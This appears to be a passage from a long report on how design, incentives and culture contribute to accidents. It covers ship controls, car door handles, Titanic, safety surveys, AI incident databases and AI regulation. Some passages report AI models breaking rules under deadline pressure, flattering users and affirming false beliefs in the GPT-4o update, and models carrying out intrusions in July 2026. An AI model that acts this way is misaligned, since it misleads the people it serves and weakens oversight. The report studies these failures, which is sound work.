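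The models' results resemble people's, but the causes may differ. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the shift occurs in human groups because they become more sensitive to the consequences of a choice, whereas the groups of models became less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial between the people involved. The mechanism behind the effect of deadlines and targets is still unknown. An employee who breaks a rule may fear for her job, be tired or want to please a manager. A model has no job to lose, but its training may have rewarded finishing the task, and it has learned from much human writing in which people under pressure cut corners.

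Experiments could separate these two possibilities. If models imitate human writing about pressure, an emotional message about a deadline should lead them to break rules more often than a neutral one with the same content. If training to finish tasks is the cause, the wording should matter less, and models should break more rules as that training continues. The cause affects which remedies are worth trying. An appeal to accountability made NASA managers more careful about near misses, but there is no good reason to expect it to work on a model whose training rewarded success however it was achieved. Removing an impossible target should help in either case.

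## Product appearance, human-like manner and product names

Kim, Liao and colleagues found that first-person phrases of doubt reduced users' errors, even though the phrases contained no medical information. A product's shape, colours and name may also affect how many errors its users make.

An aesthetic factor contributes to an accident when a maker chooses something for its looks or appeal, and the choice removes a cue, slows an action or invites misplaced trust. Showing this in a particular case requires evidence that the maker wanted appeal, not just lower cost or better function, and that a plainer product doing the same job would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Popular accounts often give evidence for only one of these points.

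### The touchscreens of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The crew steered the ship and set its speed on touchscreens, which had replaced the traditional controls a year earlier.

Miller, Rose and colleagues investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica. They report that the captain saw his inexperienced helmsman struggling to handle steering and speed together, so he ordered a second sailor to take over the speed at the neighbouring station. During the change, steering moved to that station as well. The helmsman thought the steering had failed and raised the alarm. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds later, although the steering had worked throughout.

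| What went wrong | Why | Would physical controls have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed which station had the steering | A backup mode let one station take control without the other's consent, and the screen named the station in small green text | Perhaps, but a larger display might have done as well |
| Only one of the two propellers slowed down | The software no longer linked the two throttles | Probably, because two levers in different positions are easy to see and feel |
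| Two stations took control from each other | Many sailors misunderstood what the override button did | No, because the crew needed better training |

The propellers' unequal thrust is the best evidence against the touchscreens. It made the ship turn faster towards the tanker while the officers looked for a fault in the steering. The NTSB, quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, pointed out that mechanical throttles give "immediate and tactile feedback". It concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely.

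That was one finding of 27, and the official probable cause does not include the design. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the cause was the Navy's ineffective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. The chief petty officer who trained the sailors had received less than an hour of instruction himself. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that several sailors on watch had come from a ship with significantly different steering controls. Another destroyer without the new system, the Fitzgerald, had collided with a cargo ship two months earlier and lost seven sailors.

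Looks played only a small part in the Navy's choice of touchscreen controls. The Navy mainly wanted smaller crews, and the system was meant to let as few as three people keep watch on a bridge that could hold a dozen or more. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who was responsible for the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, also mentioned a desire to use new technology. In USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), he puts the result in the category of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". The attraction of novelty comes close to an aesthetic motive, but the case is much better evidence that a flat screen can remove a cue than that styling caused the collision.

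Galinis also said that shipbuilders had a lot of freedom because no specification covered the design of the bridge. The NTSB recommended that the Navy apply ASTM F1166, a published standard for designing ship equipment to suit its operators. In 2019 the Navy decided to return to physical throttles after crews overwhelmingly preferred them in surveys. Preference is weak evidence of safety, but here it agrees with the NTSB's analysis. According to Miller and colleagues, the Navy planned to refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years. The Navy also prosecuted the captain and the chief petty officer, but nobody responsible for developing the system was known to have faced consequences.

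### Flush door handles

Tesla popularised car door handles that lie flush with the bodywork and extend electrically. Inside, a button opens an electric latch, and a separate mechanical lever is the backup. If a crash cuts the low-voltage power, the outer handles may stay retracted, and people inside have to find the lever.

A driver in the US state of Georgia could not find the mechanical door release after his 2022 Tesla Model 3 lost power in a head-on collision and caught fire, according to his complaint, quoted in *Big Changes Are Coming to Electric Vehicle Door Handles*. With a broken hip and arm, he climbed into the back, where the doors of that model have no mechanical release, and broke a window with his legs. In China, state media reported in October 2025 that the driver of a Xiaomi SU7 had died in a fire after passers-by could not open the doors, according to The Straits Times' *EV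 brands including Tesla recall record 4.3 million vehicles in China* (2026).

Kovac (2026), in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*, cites a Bloomberg investigation that identified at least 15 deaths in crashes where Tesla doors could not open. This shows that the hazard is real, but not how many of the 15 would have survived with ordinary doors, because a violent crash can jam any door or leave occupants unable to move. Comparing fires after similar crashes in cars with and without mechanical handles would give a better estimate.

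In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, refused the Georgia driver's request for a defect investigation. His was the only complaint it knew of about the releases in 179,000 cars of that model year. The lack of other complaints is weak evidence that the releases are safe, because most owners never need them and some who fail to find them may not survive to complain. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation in September 2025 into about 174,000 Model Y cars from 2021, after parents reported that they could not reopen the doors to reach children inside.

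NHTSA did grant another petition, which asked for a rule requiring a "robust and obvious" way out of every car. Existing federal rules cover locks, latches and hinges but not the position or labelling of an emergency release. Granting the petition only begins the rulemaking process, which has taken up to 15 years for other vehicle safety rules. A bill in Congress would require NHTSA to write a rule on interior releases, but neither chamber had passed it by late July.

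Huang (2026) reports in *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China's Largest NEV Recall* that Chinese manufacturers copied the flush handle for its streamlined appearance, high-tech appeal and better aerodynamics. Aerodynamics is a functional reason, since lower drag extends an electric car's range, but it applies only to the outside of the car. According to the recall notices of August 2026, the emergency releases inside were too similar in colour to the surrounding trim. A contrasting colour would have cost very little and would not have affected the range, so this is the clearest case of appearance removing a cue.

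The recall covered about 4.3 million cars from nine manufacturers, including 2.98 million Teslas. The remedies include warning labels, more visible covers for the releases and software that lowers the windows after a crash. The labels and covers are a cheap way to provide the missing cue about where the releases are. Lowering the windows is a less certain remedy because their motors also need electricity, so they have to open before the power fails.

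China's new standard requires every car door except the tailgate to have a mechanical release both inside and outside from 1 January 2027, as Li (2026) reports in *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard*. Michigan Public (2026) describes China as the first country to require such releases. The standard also regulates where the handles sit and their operating instructions, according to Günnel in *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles*. *China recalls 4.3 million cars over hidden door handles* (2026) reports that models that already have approval may keep their old design until January 2029.

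### Titanic's lifeboats

When Titanic sank in 1912, it carried about 2,200 people but had lifeboats for only 1,178. In a popular story, the White Star Line provided too few because more would have cluttered the decks and spoiled the view.

The British inquiry, under Lord Mersey, points mainly to an outdated regulation. The Board of Trade set the required number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, using a scale from 1894. The top class covered all ships of 10,000 tons and above, which needed 16 boats under davits, the cranes that lower them. Titanic measured about 46,000 tons and carried 20 boats, so it exceeded the legal minimum. Mersey recommended basing the requirement on the number of people aboard.

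Some testimony gives limited support to the story that boats were refused for the sake of the view, though neither witness described such a decision. Alexander Carlisle, a former manager at the shipyard, said he had prepared plans for davits that could handle many more boats. He recalled that lifeboats took up five or ten minutes of a meeting that lasted about four hours and also covered the ship's decoration. Alfred Chalmers, who had advised the Board of Trade, objected to encumbering the decks, but he was thinking of how many boats a crew could stow and launch. He also cited the good safety record of Atlantic shipping.

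More boats would not necessarily have saved everyone. Only about 700 people survived, because many boats left partly empty and the crew ran out of time to launch the last two properly. The evidence supports complacency and an obsolete rule as explanations for the shortage of boats much better than it supports vanity.

### Warm, flattering and fluent chatbots

Training a chatbot to be pleasant may make its answers worse, and its pleasant manner may make people less likely to question them.

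Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) tested the first possibility in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. They retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals on questions including factual and medical ones. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user expressed sadness. Models retrained to sound cold did not get worse in this way, so retraining alone does not explain the result.

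In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues report experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model and others with one that did not flatter. The flattered group became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again, which suggests that a company relying on user ratings would find it hard to detect the problem. The researchers measured intentions soon after a conversation, so the results may overstate any lasting effect.

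The evidence on voice is mixed. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Michelle Cohn, Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) found that 2,165 people using a simulated chatbot rated its information as more accurate when they heard it as well as read it. Cathy Fang, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared text with two kinds of voice in a four-week trial with 981 people. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but the advantage faded among heavy users. A human-sounding voice may therefore make people trust what they hear too much without making them more attached to the chatbot.

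Fluent prose can hide poor content. Shruthi Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people medical answers written by doctors or by AI. Participants rated AI answers that doctors had judged inaccurate about as trustworthy as answers written by doctors. The answers differed in more than style, so the study cannot isolate the effect of fluency, but it does show that readers without medical training could not rely on their impression of an answer to judge its accuracy.

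If a warmer manner makes an assistant less accurate and its user less likely to catch errors, the two effects multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a neutral assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the user catches half of the errors and accepts the other five. If a warmer version gets 20 wrong and the user catches only a quarter, the user accepts 15 errors, three times as many, although the assistant made only twice as many.

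### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI said the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), partly attributes the model's flattery to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI was therefore directly rewarding the model for appealing to users, though it did not intend to make the model flatter them.

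The review also describes how OpenAI decided to release the update. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and went ahead. The testers were at a similar disadvantage to Roger Boisjoly, who could not put a number on his concern the night before Challenger's launch. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even without precise measurements. This rule is sensible because a new kind of fault usually appears before anyone has a test for it.

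### Rules for human-like services

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can sustain something like a social relationship and excludes ordinary customer service bots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is AI. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also, at least every three hours, remind the user that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

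China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 was more ambitious than California's law. It called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for intervention when a user showed signs of dependence. It also prohibited providers from designing services to addict users or replace human contact.

Disclosure and reminders help people who forget that they are talking to a machine, but they do much less about flattery. The people who used GPT-4o in April 2025 generally knew that it was AI, and reminding them would not have made its praise more accurate. A rule against flattery would require developers to test whether a model changes a correct answer to please the user. General AI laws impose wider duties on developers, but these two sets of rules focus on companionship.

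### What a name promises

"Autopilot" is Tesla's name for a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, gave more than 2,000 drivers only the names of five such systems and asked what they thought was safe to do while using them. For Autopilot, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other four. Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

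One of the other names was Cadillac's Super Cruise, which allowed hands-free driving on certain motorways, while Autopilot did not. The names therefore gave drivers almost the opposite of the correct impression. But many respondents had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the name from that of Tesla's reputation.

A 2020 experiment by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided this problem by using invented names. Its 90 participants learned about the same system under the name "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist". In the AutonoDrive group, 42 per cent thought the name made the car sound able to drive itself, compared with 11 per cent in the DriveAssist group. The groups also received different briefings, one stressing the system's abilities and the other its limits, so differences in how they expected to use the system could come from the briefing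 as well as the name. Neither this experiment nor the earlier study measured crashes.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licences because Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. The department had to show that the advertising was misleading, but did not have to show that it had caused an accident. A separate state law in force since 2023 forbids names that would lead a reasonable person to think a partly automated car can drive itself.

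### The case for pleasing design

Attractive design can also help people use a product well. Andreas Sonderegger and Jürgen Sauer (2010) gave 60 teenagers one of two simulated mobile phones that worked identically but looked different. Those with the attractive phone judged it easier to use and completed their tasks faster. An attractive bicycle helmet can protect more people because they are more willing to wear it, and a chatbot with a kind manner may persuade someone to describe a symptom they would otherwise hide.

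Too little trust can also be dangerous. McCain's captain had seen more than 60 steering alerts in a month, mostly false alarms, and no longer trusted the automated mode, so he ordered the backup mode. This removed the safeguard against accidentally transferring steering. The crew might have kept the safeguards on if they had found the system reliable and pleasant to use, though a better appearance would not have solved the problem.

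These benefits mostly concern ordinary use. A simple style keeps everyday controls in view and hides the rest, including the emergency release, which people almost never need. As with the AI advice that Buçinca and colleagues tested, people may like the safest design least, so customer ratings and showroom trials will miss some of the danger. A carmaker could learn more by putting people who are new to the car in the back seat, cutting the power and timing how long they take to get out.

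## Surveys, safety ratings and incident counts

Accident reports and experiments can show that haste or deference causes harm, but not how common these causes are or how much harm they do across an industry. Researchers try to measure this by surveying staff, comparing countries, rating companies and counting incidents. Their data are much better for older industries, where employers have recorded injuries for decades, than for AI.

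### Safety culture surveys

Most surveys measure what researchers call safety climate, which is how staff currently perceive their organisation's treatment of safety. Questionnaires vary, but they typically ask people how strongly they agree with statements like these:

- Managers here act quickly when someone reports a hazard.
- My supervisor would rather finish late than take a short cut.
- I can report my own mistake without getting into trouble.
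- When we fall behind schedule, we bend the safety rules.

Researchers reverse the scoring of negative statements like the last one, average the answers for each team or site, and compare the averages with injury records.

In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Michael Christian and colleagues combined the results of many such studies. The correlation between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was about −0.39, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. If scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 groups with an above-average climate would have a below-average injury rate, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. A survey can therefore help an employer decide which sites to inspect first, but it will often be wrong about a particular site.

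The relationship was weaker for individual workers' perceptions. This is unsurprising, because whether one person gets hurt in a given year depends heavily on luck, much of which averages out across a group.

Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010), in *Safety climate and injuries*, examined whether a poor safety climate comes before injuries or after them. In some studies, staff filled in a safety climate questionnaire and researchers then counted later injuries. In others, researchers compared the answers with past injuries. The correlation was roughly −0.25 in the first case and −0.3 in the second, so past injuries predicted safety climate slightly better than climate predicted future injuries. Workers who have just seen a colleague lose a finger will probably think less of their managers' commitment to safety, even if the managers have changed nothing.

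Even when a survey comes before the injuries, it does not prove that the safety climate caused them. Old machines in a factory may injure many people one year, which lowers the factory's score, and injure more the next. The low score would then predict the later injuries even if the climate did not contribute to them. Beus and colleagues also found that questionnaires that covered other subjects exaggerated the relationship between scores and injuries. The most reliable predictor of injuries was how committed staff thought management was to safety.

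Survey results also depend on who answers. *Safety culture and power* reports on 13,573 air traffic staff at 21 national providers. Managers rated safety culture higher than front-line staff did, and staff in countries where hierarchy is strongly accepted rated it lower than staff elsewhere. The gap between managers and front-line staff could mean that bad news does not reach managers, or that managers are reluctant to criticise arrangements they are responsible for. In either case, an outsider who asks only managers will get too favourable a picture.

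### National culture and air accidents

The psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on power distance, the extent to which people accept unequal authority, starting with a survey of IBM employees. *Culture and flight safety in military aviation* (Soeters and Boer, 2000) compared the air forces of 14 NATO countries. According to *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017), it found more accident losses per flying hour where power distance was higher. Fourteen countries is a very small sample, and those with low power distance also tend to be richer.

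Enomoto and Geisler tried to separate the effect of culture on plane accidents from that of wealth, using data from 68 countries from 1970 to 2012. They estimated how a country's number of accidents varied with its number of flights, income per head, winter precipitation and power distance. With the other three factors held constant, a power distance score ten points higher was associated with about five more accidents over the whole period. The result was statistically significant, but three features of the analysis weaken it.

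- Income was supposed to stand in for the quality of airports, maintenance and training. In their own data, its correlation was only 0.14 with airport investment, 0.05 with airport maintenance spending and 0.19 with years of schooling. A correlation of 0.14 means that income accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in investment, so the analysis hardly controls for infrastructure at all.
- The model adds the same number of accidents whatever a country's volume of traffic. South Korea scores 20 points higher than the United States, which by this estimate means about ten extra accidents. That would be a huge effect for South Korea, which had 15 accidents in the period, and a trivial one for the United States, which had 1,335.
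- The accidents include those of corporate jets and military transports, but the flights are only those of airlines. Enomoto and Geisler also left out collisions between aircraft on a runway, a rule that would exclude Tenerife.

Their published data include striking exceptions to the pattern.

| Country | Power distance | Income per head (2011 dollars) | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
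| Malaysia | 104 | 16,136 | 0.8 |
| Nigeria | 77 | 3,617 | 75.6 |
| South Korea | 60 | 20,810 | 2.6 |
| United States | 40 | 44,806 | 4.5 |
| Canada | 39 | 35,673 | 13.8 |

A few exceptions do not refute an average tendency. Eleven Arab countries illustrate the problem better. Enomoto and Geisler gave them all a power distance score of 80 because Hofstede had scored the region as a whole. Their accident rates range from 2.8 per million flights in Qatar to 135 in Sudan, and the three poorest countries have the three highest rates. Power distance may differ among these countries, but identical scores cannot explain any of the variation in their accident rates.

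Even a sound national comparison would not show how a particular crew behaves. Suppose 70 per cent of crews in one country are deferential, against 30 per cent in another. The first country has poor runways and ten accidents per million flights, while the second has good runways and only two accidents per million. Within each country, deferential and outspoken crews crash equally often, so deference makes no difference, but comparing the two countries would suggest that it causes accidents. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy, and anyone who explains the crash of Korean Air 801 by South Korea's power distance score makes it too.

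### What crews said before they crashed

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, avoided part of this problem by studying what crews actually said. They coded 14,128 turns of conversation in the cockpit transcripts of 172 accidents, noting when someone raised a safety concern and how colleagues responded. Crew members raised concerns in all but two of the accidents.

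This can be compatible with the NTSB's finding that crews failed to monitor or challenge errors in 31 of 37 accidents, because a crew can raise one concern and miss another, or speak up too late. At Tenerife, the flight engineer asked whether the runway was clear, and the captain dismissed the question. Noort and colleagues conclude that training should put more emphasis on listening.

The transcripts also give some support to a cultural explanation. Power distance and poor listening both helped to explain how much crews spoke up. Speaking up and listening changed over the decades in which airlines introduced teamwork training, but only where power distance was low. Noort and colleagues still relied on Hofstede's scores, but related them to crews' behaviour instead of national accident totals.

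Like the NTSB's 37 cases, their sample contains only accidents, so it cannot show how often speaking up works. Speaking up could prevent 99 of every 100 dangerous situations from becoming accidents, and crews could still have spoken up in nearly all the accidents that remained.

### Interviews with AI practitioners

Injury statistics have no good equivalent in AI development, so much of the research on AI organisations relies on interviews.

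*"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States who were building AI for uses such as health care and farming. Of these, 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data caused harm later in the project. Their organisations rewarded work on models more than work on data, so problems with data often went unnoticed until after release.

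Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI in 19 organisations. Much of this work was a reaction to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and the organisations often had no clear way to reward it. Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people in similar roles at technology companies. The interviewees described three obstacles: product launches took priority, ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics companies rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships their work depended on. They also took personal risks by raising concerns.

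These accounts agree with Kroll and colleagues' list of failings, especially on incentives and haste. But the researchers did not choose their interviewees at random, and people whose job is to raise ethical concerns notice resistance that a product manager may not. The interviews show how pressure to launch can override a concern, but not how often it does. They took place before the releases and incidents of 2026.

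### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades into a score for each area, then averaged the area scores into an overall score, on which an A is worth 4.0.

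| Company | Overall grade and score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F | No |
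| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The four companies that did not answer the questionnaire also had the four lowest scores. Companies with little to report may have had less reason to answer, or reviewers may have given low grades because they had less information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot check what companies write about themselves.

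Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the questionnaire. The other is whether it endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that runs careful tests could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the ban. The effect on the overall score is probably small, but the index partly measures whether companies agree with its publisher.

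Small differences between scores mean little. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could easily disappear with different reviewers. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but the institute also added two indicators and a reviewer between editions. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is harder to attribute to such changes.

The index contains little direct evidence about safety culture, which the institute describes as hard to measure. One indicator covers whether staff feel able to report concerns, which the reviewers judge from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside reports. The questionnaire goes to the company, not to a sample of its staff. The air traffic survey suggests that the company's answers will be more favourable than its engineers' would be.

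The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but they also cited the company's enforcement of an agreement that forbids criticism of it. An employee deciding whether to report a danger will probably care more about what happened to the last person who reported one than about the wording of the policy.

The index is more useful for tracking changes in published commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Some of the new versions make a pause depend on what competitors do.

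Barkett and colleagues would expect these changes if companies were normalising deviance. To complete their test, someone would need to find out whether each change followed a competitor's move or new evidence about risk.

Nobody yet knows whether a better grade means fewer accidents. OpenAI scored highest for risk assessment, but by 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, one of its teams had already seen early signs of the behaviour that led to the July intrusion. Reviewers who relied on public documents and the company's answers could not have known this. Anthropic, which scored highest overall, also disclosed intrusions by its models in July.

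These events show how much can be missing from published evidence, but they do not show that the grades are wrong. The two companies have very capable models, run many tests and disclosed what happened, while a company that tests less may not notice a similar incident. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run by an outsider and repeated each year, would come closer to measuring what companies do in practice. It could record, for instance, how many people had in the past six months seen a run continue after a safety alert.

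### People who sign letters or leave

Public criticism by insiders is another source of evidence. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. Insiders know things that reviewers can't learn from reading a company's policies, and a specific allegation from one of them can justify an investigation.

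The number of signatures is much less informative. Satisfied staff have no reason to sign, and worried staff may keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares, so 13 signatures could mean 13 worried people or several hundred. A critical essay, such as David Robinson's on OpenAI, also cannot show how many colleagues would agree.

### How incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, is modelled on aviation's shared accident records. Anyone can submit a news article, and editors decide whether to accept it. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so deliberate misuse counts. The OECD's monitor instead uses software to scan large numbers of news articles, pick out those about AI incidents and hazards, and group articles about the same event.

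Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, examined the AI Incident Database and two other collections and found that all three relied on media coverage submitted by volunteers. Journalists prefer to cover surprising or controversial events, so a chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to appear in these databases than a hiring tool that quietly rejects good candidates.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025 and 4,743 reports about them. It gives several reasons not to treat these figures as a sample of AI accidents. Almost all the reports are in English. A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters sent only one. One prolific submitter said they stopped searching when new articles added nothing or time ran out, so the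 number of reports about an incident does not measure public interest. A small group of editors also submitted many of the reports about police technology, which may partly explain why seven incidents involve the same gunshot detection system.

### What companies disclose after harm

Aviation databases are useful because investigators add what they learn about causes. The AI Incident Database tried to get similar information by recording official responses from the companies involved. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports labelled as responses, covering 48 incidents, but only five were official statements of the intended kind. The rest were mostly comments to journalists or reactions from other people, such as victims and legislators.

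One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the maker of a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old child. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or would change.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in about 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with responses. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system made up 9.4 per cent of the total but 29 per cent of those with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes, and the "responses" came from parents, schools and politicians demanding action. Only 48 incidents had responses, so one more active editor could change these shares noticeably.

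Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies respond more seriously when they harm an organisation than when they harm ordinary users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay offended users, but when it harmed another organisation in a separate incident, it opened an investigation within a month. They call this evidence tentative. The two incidents happened years apart and differed in many other ways.

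### Counting organisational causes

Researchers can find out how common organisational causes are by classifying the causes given in many accident reports. Scott Shappell, Douglas Wiegmann and colleagues (2007) did this for 1,020 accidents in American commercial aviation between 1990 and 2002. They found far more causes involving the crew or the surroundings than causes involving supervision or the organisation. But such a study can count only the causes that investigators wrote down. If an investigator looks no further than the pilot's mistake, the report won't mention the airline's training budget, even if it contributed to the accident.

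This problem would be much worse for AI, because most entries in the AI Incident Database are based on news stories. Macrae could trace organisational causes in the Uber crash because the NTSB had published its investigation. If a researcher found "schedule pressure" in 10 per cent of AI incidents, the true share could be much higher, since few reporters see a company's schedule.

Classifying causes also requires judgement, so at least two people should do it independently. High agreement between them can be misleading when a cause is rare. If two people each assign a cause to a random 10 per cent of incidents, they will agree on about 82 per cent of incidents, mostly because neither assigned it. A good study therefore reports how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance.

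### When reports rise

The AI Incident Database held 2,052 reports by 2022, according to Lupo, and 4,743 by March 2025. The increase could be due to more accidents, more AI systems, more press interest or more active volunteers. The invented figures below show how far these factors can diverge.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems in use | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Accidents | 1,000 | 1,200 |
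| Share of accidents that reach the press | 5% | 10% |
| Accidents in the database | 50 | 120 |
| Accidents per 100 systems | 10 | 6 |

The database shows a 140 per cent increase, but accidents rose by only 20 per cent, and each system became 40 per cent less likely to have one. Someone who saw only the database would conclude that AI had become much more dangerous.

Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many accidents both have missed. Suppose one lists 100 accidents, the other lists 80, and 40 appear in both. The second database has caught 40 of the first one's 100, so it seems to catch about 40 per cent of all accidents. Its 80 entries would then imply a total of about 200 accidents, of which about 60 are in neither database. The method assumes that being in one list does not make an accident more likely to be in the other. AI databases draw on the same newspapers, so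 that assumption fails and the true total would probably be higher than the estimate.

Mandatory incident reports could reduce the reliance on newspapers, but the number of reports would still depend on whether staff recognise a problem and feel safe reporting it. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that the better-led teams had more recorded medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to admit them. An AI company that starts to encourage reporting will probably record more incidents at first. If regulators or customers punish the company for that rise, its managers will have a reason to discourage reporting.

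## What laws and standards ask of AI organisations

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents, which should make incident counts less dependent on newspapers. Some laws and standards also address the conditions that contribute to accidents, such as who is responsible for a risk, whether the person watching a system can overrule it, and what happens to an employee who reports a danger. Most are management-based regulation, which requires a company to plan and run its own risk controls without prescribing a technical result.

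The European Union regulates AI largely according to how it is used, so its rules apply to hospitals and employers as well as developers. American states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or rank emergency patients by urgency. It would cover the triage tool in the invented hospital. It would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people.

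The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the invented case, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A system that is on the market before its date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore use an old triage tool indefinitely without these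 duties applying to the tool.

The supplier had tested that tool only in a large city hospital in the daytime. The risk management duty, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9 Risk Management System*, requires a provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout a system's life. It could address this weakness, because the tool's use on night shifts in small hospitals is easy to foresee.

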